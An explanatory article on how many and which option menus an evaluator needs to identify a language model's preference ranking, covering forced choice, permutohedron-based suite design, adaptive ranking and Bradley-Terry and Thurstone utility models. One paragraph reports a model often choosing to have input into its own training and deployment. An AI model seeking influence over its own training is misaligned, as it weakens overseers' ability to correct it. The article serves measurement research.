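# How rich a set of evaluation options must be to identify an AI model's preferences

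## What a forced choice reveals about a model

Preference elicitation means offering someone a set of options and inferring from their choices how they rank the options. Economists have long done this with people. *Minimal Experiments* (Healy and Leo, 2022) describes an early example from 1951, in which Rousseas and Hart asked subjects to rank three plates of eggs and bacon. Researchers now ask large language models the same kind of question. The options may be tasks, events in the world, or changes to the model's own circumstances. How much an evaluator can conclude depends on which options were offered together and how often the evaluator asked.

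Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, which describes the company's tests of the model before release, ranks 3,600 tasks using the model's choices between two tasks at a time. Creative worldbuilding ranked near the top, and requests for help with untraceable sabotage ranked near the bottom. Asking about every possible pair would have taken almost 6.5 million questions, so Anthropic ran 50 rounds of a Swiss tournament, which matches entries with similar results so far, and fitted a score for each task to the outcomes.

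Some decisions about models rely on measurements of their preferences. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, gives two examples from Anthropic, which has promised to question models about their retirement before it happens and lets some Claude models leave a distressing conversation. But published studies of these preferences disagree with one another, as Hung also notes, so it matters what a given set of questions can establish.

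### Options, menus and rankings

A small example will do for most of what follows. An evaluator wants to know how a model ranks five tasks:

- explain a concept
- troubleshoot a fault
- give a moral judgement
- recommend a product
- sort a list

A sixth possibility is to decline, which economists call an outside option. Including this option lets the evaluator identify which tasks are acceptable to the model, namely those it ranks above declining.

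Each of the six is an option. A menu is any set of two or more options that the evaluator offers in one question, and a menu of two is a pair. All the menus in one evaluation make up the suite. In a forced choice, the model must pick exactly one option from the menu. Other formats allow more kinds of answer. *Mind the Gap* (2026), for instance, gives a model a moral dilemma with two possible actions and also accepts the answers "equal" and "depends". A forced choice makes the model pick an option even if it has no leaning, so a single answer can't show whether the leaning is strong or absent.

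A ranking is an order of all six options from most to least preferred. Kumar (2026), in *Identifiable Preference Types and Optimal Menu-Choice Experiments*, sets out the standard assumptions. The ranking compares every pair of options and has no ties. It is also transitive, so if explaining ranks above troubleshooting, and troubleshooting above sorting, then explaining ranks above sorting. The chooser always picks the highest-ranked option on the menu. Whether a language model behaves this way has to be tested, but the assumptions make it possible to calculate exactly how much an answer reveals about the ranking.

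Six options can be ranked in 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 720 ways. Suppose the evaluator offers all six and the model picks "explain a concept". This choice rules out every ranking with a different option at the top. The other five options can still follow in any order, so 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 rankings remain.

A choice from a smaller menu rules out fewer rankings. Each option on a menu of *k* ranks highest of the *k* in an equal share of the 720 rankings, so one choice leaves 720/*k* rankings possible.

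| Options on the menu | Number of such menus | Rankings left after one choice |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 360 |
| 3 | 20 | 240 |
| 4 | 15 | 180 |
| 5 | 6 | 144 |
| 6 | 1 | 120 |

That makes 57 menus. A suite can contain any combination of them, so there are about 144 quadrillion possible suites, and an evaluator needs some principle for choosing one.

The table gives the value of a question only when it is asked first, because later questions can overlap with earlier ones. Once the model has picked "explain a concept" from the full menu, asking it to choose between "explain a concept" and "sort a list" adds nothing, because the first answer already settled it. Asking it to choose between "troubleshoot a fault" and "decline" would still cut the 120 remaining rankings to 60, because the first answer did not rank the other five options against each other.

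### Preference as a disposition to choose

Economists call a preference "revealed" when they infer it from what people choose, and "stated" when people say what they want but nothing depends on the answer. For language models, it is useful to define "preference" by choices, without implying feelings such as liking or dread. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, use the word for a stable disposition to choose certain kinds of task, and take no position on whether models have experiences.

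This leaves aside the dispute over whether anything lies behind the choices. In *A warning about 'model welfare'*, the DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman (2026) writes that AI systems do not feel and have no "innate preferences or underlying motivations". Someone who agrees with him can still accept that a model picks explanation over sorting nine times in ten, and use that fact to predict what it will do. Someone who thinks models may have interests starts from the same fact but needs a further argument about what it means.

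A forced choice also doesn't show why the model chose as it did. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 forced choices between a change in its own circumstances, such as a say in how it is trained, and an improvement in its helpfulness. In 73% of the responses that chose the change in circumstances, the model argued that the change would benefit users, although the choice alone would suggest concern for its own situation. When Anthropic excluded every response that made this argument, whichever option it chose, the rate at which Mythos 5 chose to have input into its own deployment fell from 74% to 7%. The written argument may not have caused the choice, but the choices alone would not have raised the possibility that the model was trying to benefit users.

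More basically, the wording of the question determines what the ranking measures. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) applies one forced-choice procedure to jokes, moral dilemmas, the populations of American cities and the half-lives of atoms. The last two have right answers, so a model that picks the larger city is showing what it knows, even though its choices have the same form as choices between jokes and an evaluator can fit a ranking to both in the same way. "Which task would you rather do?" and "Which task are you better at?" could also give two different orders of the five tasks.

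### Described choices and performed choices

In many studies the model chooses between descriptions of outcomes, and its choice doesn't make either outcome happen. One widely used format, which Hung reuses word for word, asks the model to choose between two described states of the world. Wang and colleagues give examples of the outcomes used in earlier work of this type, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%.

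Wang and colleagues required each of their 20 models to name an option on the first line of its response and then do that task. They compare this with a practice in experimental economics, where researchers arrange the rewards so that subjects do best by answering truthfully. A person who will receive the option she picks has a reason to pick the one she wants, and Wang and colleagues argue that a model's stake in the choice is the task it will have to do.

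The comparison holds only up to a point, because money is worth something to a human subject, while nobody has shown that doing a dull task leaves a model worse off. The format does at least make the answer determine what the model does next, so the evaluator observes what the model does as well as what it chooses. For the longest tasks, which came from a benchmark of professional work, the evaluator saw only the start of the job, because Wang and colleagues stopped the output after 300 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). They did not tell the model about this limit before it chose.

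A choice remains hypothetical however vividly it is described. An earlier study by Gu, Wang and Han first asked models whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, then told them they were in control of the trolley, and treated the second answer as a revealed preference. Wang and colleagues object that the trolley was still hypothetical and that a model was unlikely to have believed it was real. This objection seems right because neither answer had any effect, although the added context in the second question may well change what a model says.

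An evaluator can only describe some options to a model. Hung's list of outcomes, for example, includes shutdown and the deletion of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make the model what it is. Nobody is going to carry these out to check an answer. The five tasks in the example can be either described or carried out, so an evaluator can run every menu both ways. The number of rankings is the same either way, but the two resulting orders may differ. Hung cites work by Tagliabue and Dung that compared what models report about themselves with what they choose in a behavioural task, and found that the two can disagree. Evaluators should therefore state which kind of choice produced a result.

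### Identification and estimation

An evaluation can fail to identify a model's preferences because it offered the wrong menus or because it collected too few answers. Fixing one of these problems does not fix the other.

Even if the evaluator repeats each menu until chance plays no part in the result, whether the answers identify the model's ranking depends on which menus are in the suite. Let top(*P*, *M*) be the option on menu *M* that stands highest in ranking *P*. Two rankings *P* and *Q* are indistinguishable under a suite if top(*P*, *M*) = top(*Q*, *M*) for every menu *M* in it, and repeating those menus will not separate them. The rankings consistent with the answers form the identified set, and a conclusion is identified when it holds for all of them. After the choice from the full menu, the identified set contains 120 rankings. All of them put "explain a concept" first, so the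 favourite is identified, but second place is not, because the rankings disagree about it.

That single menu was enough for an evaluator who only wanted to know the favourite. Economists describe such aims by sorting rankings into types, so that the evaluator doesn't need to distinguish between rankings of the same type. If only the favourite matters, the 720 rankings fall into six types of 120 each. Healy and Leo ask which menus are enough to identify the type, and they allow the answers to reveal more than that. Kumar requires that the answers reveal only the type, partly to protect the privacy of human respondents. Evaluators of AI models will rarely mind learning more than the type, so they usually need only Healy and Leo's condition.

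A suite that never offers "decline" can't fully identify a model's preferences, even if it includes all ten pairs of the five tasks. The answers determine the complete order of the tasks, but "decline" could still stand in any of six places: above all the tasks, below them all, or in one of the four gaps between them. A model that would turn down every task if it could may give the same answers as one that would gladly do all five, however many times the evaluator repeats the questions.

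Published data have the same kind of gaps. The example's five tasks come from experiments by Wang and colleagues, in which models tended to favour explaining concepts and troubleshooting over giving moral judgements and recommending products. Sorting came from a separate experiment, in which the model chose between a shorter and a longer list. Because sorting was never offered alongside the other four tasks, we cannot tell from the choices how it ranks among them.

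Estimating a preference reliably takes repeated answers, because a language model normally draws its words at random from a probability distribution and can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose a model picks "explain a concept" over "sort a list" in 70% of trials, and the evaluator wants to know which it picks more often. A single trial gives the wrong answer 30% of the time. The majority of five independent trials is wrong about 16% of the time, and the majority of fifteen about 5%. The evaluator can therefore reduce the error by repeating the question, without adding options to the menu. Hung asked each question five times.

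Repeating a forced choice averages out only random errors. If a model favours whichever option is listed first, that bias will be the same in every trial, and the evaluator has to swap the order to detect it.

Questions cost money and take time, so an evaluator who tests more pairs can repeat each one fewer times. With 150 questions, an evaluator can present all 15 pairs to the model ten times each, or only the ten pairs of tasks fifteen times each. The second plan gives more reliable evidence of how the model ranks the tasks, but no evidence of which ones it would decline.

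## Which menus a given question about the ranking requires

Assume for now that the model satisfies the standard assumptions about rankings and choices, and that its answers don't vary randomly. Then one answer per menu is enough, and the evaluator only has to decide which menus to include.

With the six options of the running example (five tasks and "decline"), answering some questions about the ranking takes one menu, while answering others takes fifteen. It is hard to guess how many menus a question requires from how detailed it sounds. For example, the full menu is enough to find the model's favourite option, but finding its least favourite takes all fifteen two-option menus.

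### Rankings on a graph

Healy and Leo, whose paper has since appeared in a journal as *Which experiments test a model?*, give a general method for finding the menus. They illustrate it with plates of eggs and bacon. Plate *a* has three eggs and three pieces of bacon, plate *b* has one egg and two pieces, and plate *c* has two eggs and one piece. Economists often assume that people prefer more of everything, which they call monotonicity. Plate *a* has the most of both foods, so a subject with monotonic preferences must rank it first. To find out whether a subject does, the experimenter takes five steps:

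1. Write down every possible ranking as a point. Three plates have six rankings, written *abc*, *acb* and so on, with the favourite first.
2. Draw a line between two rankings if swapping two neighbouring options turns one into the other. *abc* and *acb* get a line, but *abc* and *cba* don't, because turning one into the other takes three swaps.
3. Label each line with the menus from which the rankings at its two ends would choose differently.
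4. Sort the rankings into types, and mark every line that joins rankings of different types.
5. Choose menus until every marked line has at least one of them on its label.

Mathematicians call this graph a permutohedron. For three options it is a hexagon, with these six lines:

| Line | Menus on its label | Marked for "*a* is first" | Marked for "*a* is not last" |
|---|---|---|---|
| *abc* – *acb* | {*b*, *c*} | | |
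| *acb* – *cab* | {*a*, *c*}, {*a*, *b*, *c*} | yes | |
| *cab* – *cba* | {*a*, *b*} | | yes |
| *cba* – *bca* | {*b*, *c*}, {*a*, *b*, *c*} | | |
| *bca* – *bac* | {*a*, *c*} | | yes |
| *bac* – *abc* | {*a*, *b*}, {*a*, *b*, *c*} | yes | |

A menu of just the two swapped plates separates the two rankings wherever the swap happens. The menu of all three plates separates them only if the swap is at the top of the ranking, because if it is at the bottom, both subjects would pick the plate they both rank first.

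To test monotonicity, the experimenter must separate the two rankings that put *a* first from the other four. Two lines connect these groups, and both of their labels include {*a*, *b*, *c*}. The experimenter therefore only needs to offer all three plates once, and the subject passes by picking *a*.

A test of convexity needs different menus. Convexity is the assumption that people like mixtures, so a plate halfway between two others can't be worse than both. Suppose *a* now has two eggs and two pieces of bacon, *b* has three eggs and one piece, and *c* has one egg and three pieces. Plate *a* is halfway between the other two, so a subject with convex preferences can't rank it last, which excludes *bca* and *cba*. The two marked lines have only one menu each on their labels, {*a*, *c*} and {*a*, *b*}, so the experimenter needs both pairs. The subject passes by picking *a* at least once. Offering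 all three plates would not be enough, because someone who picks *b* might rank *a* second or third.

Healy and Leo prove that checking the marked lines is enough, even though most pairs of rankings have no line between them. The proof uses shortest routes on the graph. A shortest route between two rankings swaps each pair of options on which they disagree exactly once, and never swaps a pair on which they agree. Suppose two rankings of different types imply the same choice from every menu in a suite. Then every ranking on a shortest route between them must imply those choices too. If one of them implied choosing *y* from a menu where the rankings at both ends imply *x*, then *x* and *y* would have to swap and later swap back, which never happens on a shortest route. The type has to change at some step along the route. That step is a marked line, and no menu in the suite is on its label,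 because the rankings on either side of it imply the same choices. So a suite that covers every marked line distinguishes any two rankings of different types.

Choosing the menus is then a set-cover problem, which Healy and Leo solve with an integer program. Each menu has a weight of 1 plus a small amount for each option on it, and the program finds the collection with the lowest total weight that covers every marked line. This collection has the fewest menus possible and, among collections of that size, the fewest options in total. An experimenter who cares about money or privacy can use other weights.

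But the graph grows quickly. Six options give 720 rankings and 1,800 lines, while ten give over 3.6 million rankings and 16 million lines. Healy and Leo accept that the smallest suite may be hard to compute when there are many options. They suggest that a researcher might work with a subset of the options, but warn that passing on the subset doesn't guarantee passing on the whole set. For the questions that matter most here, an evaluator can find the smallest suite by reasoning about the labels.

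Assumptions about the ranking can also reduce the number of menus needed. Suppose the experimenter assumes convexity and wants to know which of the four remaining rankings a subject has. The menus {*a*, *b*, *c*} and {*b*, *c*} are enough, because *a* can't be last. If the subject's favourite is *b* or *c*, then *a* must be second. If the favourite is *a*, the choice from {*b*, *c*} shows which option is second. An experimenter who also wants to check convexity needs all three pairs. If the assumption is false, the two menus can give the wrong ranking. A subject with the excluded ranking *bca* picks *b* from both menus, as a subject with the ranking *bac* would, so the experimenter records *bac* and can't detect the error from these choices.

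### First place, last place and the acceptable tasks

For the running example, the method gives these suites, with all menus set in advance:

| Question | Smallest fixed suite |
|---|---|
| Which option is the favourite? | the full menu of six |
| Is "decline" first? | the full menu of six |
| Is "decline" last? | 5 pairs, each task with "decline" |
| Which tasks rank above "decline"? | the same 5 pairs |
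| Which option is last? | all 15 pairs |
| What is the complete ranking? | all 15 pairs |

Two neighbouring rankings have different favourites only if they differ by a swap of the top two options. Any menu that contains both of those options distinguishes the two rankings. The full menu contains every option, so one question is enough to find the favourite. An evaluator who uses a fixed suite of pairs needs all fifteen to find it, because any two of the six options might hold the top two places.

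"Decline" is last when the model would accept all five tasks. Establishing this requires distinguishing each ranking with "decline" last from the one in which "decline" has swapped places with the task just above it. These two rankings differ only in their bottom two places, so only the model's choice between that task and "decline" can distinguish them. Any of the five tasks could be the one just above "decline", so all five pairs are needed. The full menu helps little, because if the model picks "explain a concept" from it, "decline" could still hold any place from second to sixth.

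Finding out whether a model would accept any of the five tasks therefore takes fewer choices than finding out whether it would accept all of them. If the model chooses something other than "decline" from the full menu, at least one task is acceptable. Establishing that all five are acceptable takes five choices, even if each question can depend on earlier answers, because the model must choose a task at least once before the evaluator can place it above "decline", and each choice selects only one option. An adaptive suite saves questions only when the model would not accept every task, because the evaluator can stop at the first task that loses to "decline".

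The same five pairs also show which tasks are acceptable, because the five answers identify one of the 32 possible sets of acceptable tasks. An evaluator who only wants to know whether "decline" is last therefore learns the whole acceptable set without presenting any more menus.

Finding the option in last place requires a menu for every pair of the six options, because any two might hold the bottom two places and only a choice between those two shows which is last. Letting the subject choose several options from a menu avoids this. Healy and Leo extend their method to such menus, and their convexity test then takes one question instead of two. The subject picks two of the three plates and passes if *a* is one of them. An evaluator could likewise ask the model to pick five of the six options, and the option it leaves out would be its least preferred.

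### Why a complete ranking takes every pair

The argument about last place gives a short proof that a fixed suite for the complete ranking must contain every pair.

Take any two options, *x* and *y*. Consider two rankings that put all the other options at the top in the same order, and differ only in that one ends with *x* then *y* and the other ends with *y* then *x*. Now look at what a model with either ranking would choose from each kind of menu:

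- If the menu contains any of the other options, both rankings lead to the same choice, because the best of those options stands above *x* and *y* in both.
- If the menu contains only *x* and *y*, the two rankings lead to different choices.

There are no other menus, since a menu has at least two options. So a suite without the pair {*x*, *y*} can't separate these two rankings, however many larger menus it includes. The same is true for every choice of *x* and *y*, so the suite needs all *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of its *n* options. These pairs are also sufficient without any larger menus, because they show how any two options compare.

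This result concerns a suite that works for every possible ranking, but for a given ranking a missing pair often does little harm. If the evaluator leaves out {*x*, *y*} and some third option ranks between them, their order follows by transitivity. The omission matters only when *x* and *y* are neighbours in the model's ranking, which is true in a third of all rankings of six options but only 2% of rankings of 100.

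### Learning the type and nothing more

The suites so far may reveal more than the type, and economists have studied when an evaluator can avoid this. *Constrained preference elicitation* (Azrieli, Chambers and Healy, 2021) considers three options and an experimenter who only wants to know whether *x* is the subject's favourite. Offering all three settles this, but if *x* is not the favourite, the choice also shows which of the others is. Offering *x* with each of the others in separate pairs settles it too, but can also reveal the order of options further down. The paper shows that no set of menus reveals only whether *x* is first. Coarser information is therefore not always easier to get by itself, since the set of all pairs reveals exactly the complete ranking, which contains far more information.

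Azrieli and colleagues study how to give subjects a reason to answer truthfully. In one standard scheme, the experimenter draws one of the menus at random and gives the subject whatever she chose from it. This rewards honest choices from every menu, whatever the subject believes about the odds of the draw. They show that if the reward has to work for all such beliefs, an experimenter can get truthful reports of a type exactly when some set of menus reveals the type and nothing more. If subjects believe the stated odds, the experimenter can get truthful reports in more cases. For instance, a subject can name her least preferred option and receive one of the others with equal chances. Naming any other option would only make her worse off.

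Kumar uses the way menus separate rankings on the graph to give a complete test for whether a suite can reveal a type without revealing more. The rankings that produce a given set of answers are always connected, meaning that swapping adjacent options can turn any of them into any other without changing an answer on the way. This rules out a type containing only *abc* and *cba*, since every path between them passes through other rankings.

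A menu that reveals a swap at one place in the ranking also reveals it in at least one other place. Suppose *x* ranks directly above *y* and *z*. A menu that reveals a swap of *y* and *z* has to contain both and leave out *x*, because the model would choose *x* over either of them. If *x* moves directly below them, the same menu still reveals the swap. So a suite that shows the order of *y* and *z* when *x* is directly above them also shows it when *x* is directly below them.

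Kumar's remaining conditions are similar. For example, whether a swap matters can't depend on the order of two other options elsewhere in the ranking. Kumar proves that a suite can reveal a set of types exactly if and only if the types satisfy all of these conditions.

A request for the model's two best acceptable tasks, in no particular order, fails the test because any suite that always identifies this shortlist also reveals the order within it. If "explain a concept" ranks first, the shortlist depends on whether "troubleshoot a fault" or "recommend a product" ranks second, so the suite needs a menu that contains troubleshooting and recommending but not explaining. If a model instead ranks troubleshooting and recommending in the top two places and explaining third, the shortlist is the same whichever of the two comes first, but the model's choice from that menu reveals which one does.

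Listing the best three or four acceptable tasks out of five raises the same difficulty. Kumar finds that the only shortlists that avoid it are the single favourite and the set of all acceptable tasks. This result covers rules that list only acceptable tasks, never list a task while omitting a better one, list at least one task whenever any is acceptable, and treat all tasks alike.

Five menus are enough to identify the two best acceptable tasks, if the evaluator accepts also learning which of the two the model prefers. Each menu contains "decline" and all but one of the tasks, with a different task left out each time. If the favourite is a task, it wins on the four menus that contain it, and the runner-up wins on the fifth. If the runner-up is "decline", the shortlist contains only the favourite. If "decline" wins on all five menus, the shortlist is empty.

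Kumar also shows that when a suite can reveal the types exactly, there is a single smallest suite, and every other suite that does so contains it. To identify only the favourite, the smallest suite is the full menu alone. Any menu that leaves out an option reveals too much, because a model whose favourite is missing still has to choose among the rest, and so reveals something about the lower places. For the set of acceptable tasks, swaps at the bottom force each of the five pairs with "decline" into the suite, as before. In general, Kumar shows that certain menus are required in this way and that together they reveal the types, so any further menu is redundant.

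The smallest suite therefore also uses the fewest resources, whatever each menu requires, provided that adding a menu never lowers the total. An evaluator who is willing to learn more than the type doesn't have this guarantee. To find out whether a model's ranking of three options is exactly *acb*, for example, the evaluator can offer {*b*, *c*} along with either {*a*, *c*} or {*a*, *b*, *c*}. Both suites have two menus, and which is better depends on whether a longer menu uses more resources.

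### Fixed and adaptive suites

A fixed suite contains many pairs that turn out to be unnecessary, because their answers follow from other answers by transitivity. But the evaluator can't know in advance which pairs these will be. In an adaptive suite, the evaluator chooses each pair after seeing the earlier answers, and can skip any pair whose answer already follows from them.

This saving has a limit. Each question about a pair has two possible answers, so *q* questions can produce at most 2^*q* different patterns of answers. There are *n*! rankings of *n* options (*n*! is *n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1), and each needs its own pattern. Some rankings therefore take at least log₂(*n*!) questions, rounded up, to identify.

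A simple method called binary insertion comes close to this limit. The evaluator builds an ordered list one option at a time. They compare each new option with the middle one in the list, then with the middle one of the half it belongs in, and so on until only one place is left. The table shows how many questions each approach needs.

| Options | Fixed suite of pairs | Adaptive pairs: minimum | Binary insertion: at most | Shrinking menu |
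|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15 | 10 | 11 | 5 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 525 | 573 | 99 |
| 500 | 124,750 | 3,768 | 3,989 | 499 |

The advantage of adapting is modest for six options and very large for hundreds. For the 3,600 tasks that Anthropic ranked with Mythos 5, the adaptive minimum is about 37,300 of the almost 6.5 million pairs. These figures all assume noiseless answers. In binary insertion, a single wrong answer can send an option into the wrong half of the list, and later questions about that option won't correct the error. An adaptive suite also relies on transitivity to fill in the pairs it skips, so it provides little evidence of whether the model's choices are transitive. It also requires the evaluator to wait for each answer before choosing the next question, instead of asking them all at once as with a fixed suite.

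The last column of the table comes from a method that uses larger menus. The evaluator offers all *n* options, removes the one the model picks, offers the remaining *n* − 1, and continues down to the last pair. The order of removal gives the full ranking in *n* − 1 choices. If the model can pick only one option at a time, no method can use fewer choices, because the evaluator must see the model pick every option except the lowest-ranked at least once to place it above the next one down.

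Asking fewer questions can give the model more to read. With 100 options, the shrinking menus list 5,049 options in total, counting repeats, while the adaptive minimum of 525 pairs lists 1,050. The shrinking-menu method also depends on the model choosing as reliably from 100 options as from two.

### Describing options by their attributes

An evaluator who knows how the options are related can rank them with far fewer adaptive questions. Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, compare this to an eye test. An optician can find a good prescription among millions by asking "better or worse?" a handful of times, because she understands how the lenses differ.

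Their method assumes that each option has a position given by its values on *d* attributes. For tasks, these might be answer length and problem difficulty. The chooser has an ideal point in the same space and ranks the options by how close they are to it. The evaluator knows the options' positions but not the ideal point. The method also covers choosers who score each option by a weighted sum of its attributes.

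When the model picks one option over another, its ideal point must lie on the chosen option's side of the boundary halfway between them. The boundaries for all the pairs divide the space into cells, and each cell corresponds to one ranking. There are far fewer cells than possible orderings of the options. Jamieson and Nowak give a formula for the number of cells. For six options, it gives 16 rankings with one attribute and 101 with two, compared with 720 if every ordering were allowed.

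In general, the number of rankings grows like *n*^(2*d*), so the minimum number of questions grows like 2*d* log₂ *n*. With two attributes, the minimum falls from 525 pairs to 24 for 100 options, and from 3,768 to 33 for 500. Jamieson and Nowak describe a procedure that comes within a constant multiple of *d* log *n* on average:

1. Put the options in random order and add them to the ranking one at a time.
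2. For each new option, go through its pairs with the options already in the ranking.
3. If the boundary for a pair misses the region where the ideal point can still lie, fill in the answer without asking.
4. If the boundary crosses that region, ask the model, and use its answer to shrink the region.

The region soon becomes small, so most boundaries miss it. When the evaluator adds the *k*th option, the chance that a given pair of that option and an earlier one is still open is of the order of 1/*k*². There are *k* − 1 such pairs, so placing the option takes about 1/*k* questions on average, apart from a factor that depends on *d*. The total over all *n* options therefore grows like log *n*.

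The average treats all possible rankings as equally likely. With two or more attributes, some arrangements of the options can require at least *n* − 1 questions, which is 99 for 100 options. The saving also depends on choosing the questions one at a time. Jamieson and Nowak show that an evaluator who picks pairs in advance or at random needs almost all of them. With 100 options and two attributes, their bound implies that such an evaluator needs at least about 3,500 of the 4,950 pairs to have even a 50% chance of identifying the ranking.

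The method can go badly wrong if the attributes are not the ones that drive the model's choices. Suppose an evaluator places five tasks on a single scale by the length of a typical answer, from shortest to longest, with equal gaps between them: sorting, recommending, moral judgement, troubleshooting, explaining. If the model picks explaining over troubleshooting, the evaluator infers that its ideal length is near the top of the scale. That settles all ten pairs and gives the ranking: explaining, troubleshooting, moral judgement, recommending, sorting. But a model that prefers long answers and ranks moral judgement last because it dislikes giving moral judgements would make the same choice. The evaluator would wrongly put moral judgement third, without ever asking the model to choose between it and sorting or recommending.

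Using more attributes makes such a mistake less likely but reduces the saving. Once the number of attributes reaches *n* − 1, or five for six options, every ranking is possible again and the saving disappears.

Jamieson and Nowak also offer a version for cases where the attributes or the answers are only approximately right. It tolerates some wrong comparisons, even if asking again would give the same wrong answer, and finds a ranking that is probably close to correct using on the order of *d* log² *n* questions. This helps if a limited share of the comparisons are wrong, but it gives less protection against a missing attribute that reverses a large share of them, as a strong dislike of one kind of task might if many of the options were of that kind. A simple safeguard is to ask some of the questions that the attributes have supposedly settled. In the example, offering moral judgement and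 sorting as a pair would reveal the mistake.

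## Measuring how strongly a model prefers one option from repeated choices

The suites described so far assume that a model always gives the same answer to the same menu, but models' answers often vary, and an evaluator can learn from the variation. If a model picks "explain a concept" over "sort a list" 95% of the time, but over "troubleshoot a fault" only 55% of the time, troubleshooting seems much closer to explaining in the model's preferences than sorting is. To calculate how far apart the options are from these frequencies, the evaluator has to assume something about the noise in the model's choices. With that assumption, the evaluator can also learn the same amount from far fewer pairs.

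### From frequencies to utilities

In a random utility model, each option has an average utility, and every choice adds fresh random noise to it. The chooser picks whichever option has the higher total. The evaluator sees only how often each option is chosen and infers the average utilities from those frequencies.

The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, gives the probability of choosing *x* over *y* as

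P(*x* over *y*) = e^*u*(*x*) / (e^*u*(*x*) + e^*u*(*y*))

where *u*(*x*) and *u*(*y*) are the two utilities. Rearranging gives *u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*) = ln(P / (1 − P)), the logarithm of the odds. A model that picks explaining over sorting in 70% of trials therefore has a utility gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, between them.

Thurstone's model, from 1927, uses the normal distribution instead. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, fitted a version of it to language models' choices among 500 described outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot:

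P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)))

Here μ is an option's average utility, σ² is the variance of its noise, and Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. In a simpler version called Case V, every option has the same variance.

The two models make different assumptions about noise:

- Bradley-Terry assumes that the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, a slightly lopsided bell curve, with the same spread for every option.
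- Thurstone's model assumes normal noise, with the same spread for every option in Case V and a separate spread for each in the version that Mazeika and colleagues used.

Both also assume that the noise in one option is unrelated to the noise in the other, which can be tested with menus of three or more options. Some choices violate this assumption. For example, a model will presumably choose five dollars over four every time, and a million dollars over four every time. The estimated gap in value is infinite in both cases, although the difference in dollars is much smaller in the first. How often a model picks one option over another indicates how much more it values that option only if the noise is about the same size in every comparison.

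### How five pairs can replace fifteen

Suppose an evaluator offers each of the five tasks against "decline". Without a model of the noise, these five pairs only show which tasks are acceptable. Now suppose the model picks explaining over declining 88% of the time, and troubleshooting over declining 73% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, explaining is 2 units above declining and troubleshooting is 1 unit above it. Explaining is therefore 1 unit above troubleshooting, so the evaluator can predict, without offering that pair, that the model would pick explaining over troubleshooting 73% of the time.

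The same reasoning works whenever the comparison graph is connected, meaning that a chain of compared pairs links any two options. The evaluator adds up the gaps along the chain to get the gap between the two options. Connecting *n* options takes only *n* − 1 pairs, so six options need 5 pairs instead of 15, and 100 options need 99 instead of 4,950.

The earlier proof that a complete ranking requires offering every pair assumed noiseless answers. Under Bradley-Terry, swapping the utilities of the bottom two options changes how often each is chosen over the other options, so the evaluator can detect the swap without offering those two as a pair.

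The choices determine the utilities only up to a constant, because adding 10 to every utility leaves all the gaps unchanged. An evaluator can fix the constant by setting the utility of "decline" to zero, but this is not enough if the graph is not connected. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) point out in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* that the utilities are then not identifiable, because all the utilities in one part could rise or fall by the same amount without affecting any choice probability. This is why even Bradley-Terry can't place sorting among the other four tasks that Wang and colleagues tested, though one linking pair would be enough.

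With only *n* − 1 pairs, the evaluator can't check whether the noise assumption is true. Six options have five free utilities, so Bradley-Terry and Case V can each fit any five frequencies exactly, as long as none is 0% or 100%. But the two models can make different predictions about pairs that weren't compared. Suppose the evaluator compares the six options in a chain, each with the next one down, and the better option wins 73% of the time at every step. Bradley-Terry predicts that the bottom option would beat the top one about once in 150 choices, while Case V predicts about once in 1,000.

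### Allowing some options to be noisier than others

A separate variance for each option makes Thurstone's model more realistic, but also harder to identify. With *n* options, the model has *n* averages and *n* variances. Two of these 2*n* numbers are arbitrary, because the evaluator can add a constant to all the averages, or stretch the whole scale, without changing any choice probability. This leaves 2*n* − 2 free parameters.

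For three options that means four parameters, but there are only three pairs and so only three frequencies. No number of repeats can then determine all four. For example, these two sets of utilities produce exactly the same frequencies:

| Option | Average and variance, first version | Average and variance, second version |
|---|---|---|
| Explain a concept | 2.0 and 1.00 | 2.0 and 0.20 |
| Troubleshoot a fault | 1.0 and 1.00 | 1.2 and 1.08 |
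| Sort a list | 0.0 and 1.00 | 0.0 and 1.80 |

In both versions, explaining beats troubleshooting 76% of the time, troubleshooting beats sorting 76% of the time, and explaining beats sorting 92% of the time. But the first version puts troubleshooting halfway between the other two tasks, while the second puts it closer to explaining. With four options, there are six parameters and six pairs, so the number of pairs no longer rules out identification, though it doesn't guarantee it.

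The order of the three tasks is the same in both versions because, in this model, the option with the higher average always wins more than half the time. But this guarantees the order only if the evaluator has offered every pair. In the example where explaining beats declining 88% of the time and troubleshooting beats declining 73% of the time, explaining has the higher average if all variances are equal. If troubleshooting had nine times the variance of the other two options, it would have the higher average and would win about 54% of direct choices against explaining. So an evaluator who infers a complete ranking from *n* − 1 pairs is assuming that all options are equally noisy.

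### When the estimates are finite

Evaluators usually estimate utilities by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed answers most probable. These values may not exist, even when the comparison graph is connected. If "explain a concept" wins every time it appears, raising its utility always makes those wins more probable, so no finite value is best. The same happens if a group of options never loses to the rest.

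Ford found the exact condition for finite estimates in 1957. Bong and Rinaldo (2021), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, state that however one divides the options into two groups, some option in each group must have beaten some option in the other. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) expresses the condition with a graph that has an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison. The estimates are finite and unique, apart from the arbitrary constant, exactly when one can follow the arrows from any option to any other.

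An evaluator can only check this condition after collecting the answers. In a chain or a star, removing any pair disconnects the graph, so the model must choose each option at least once in every pair. Extra pairs relax this requirement, because an option that always wins in one pair may lose in another.

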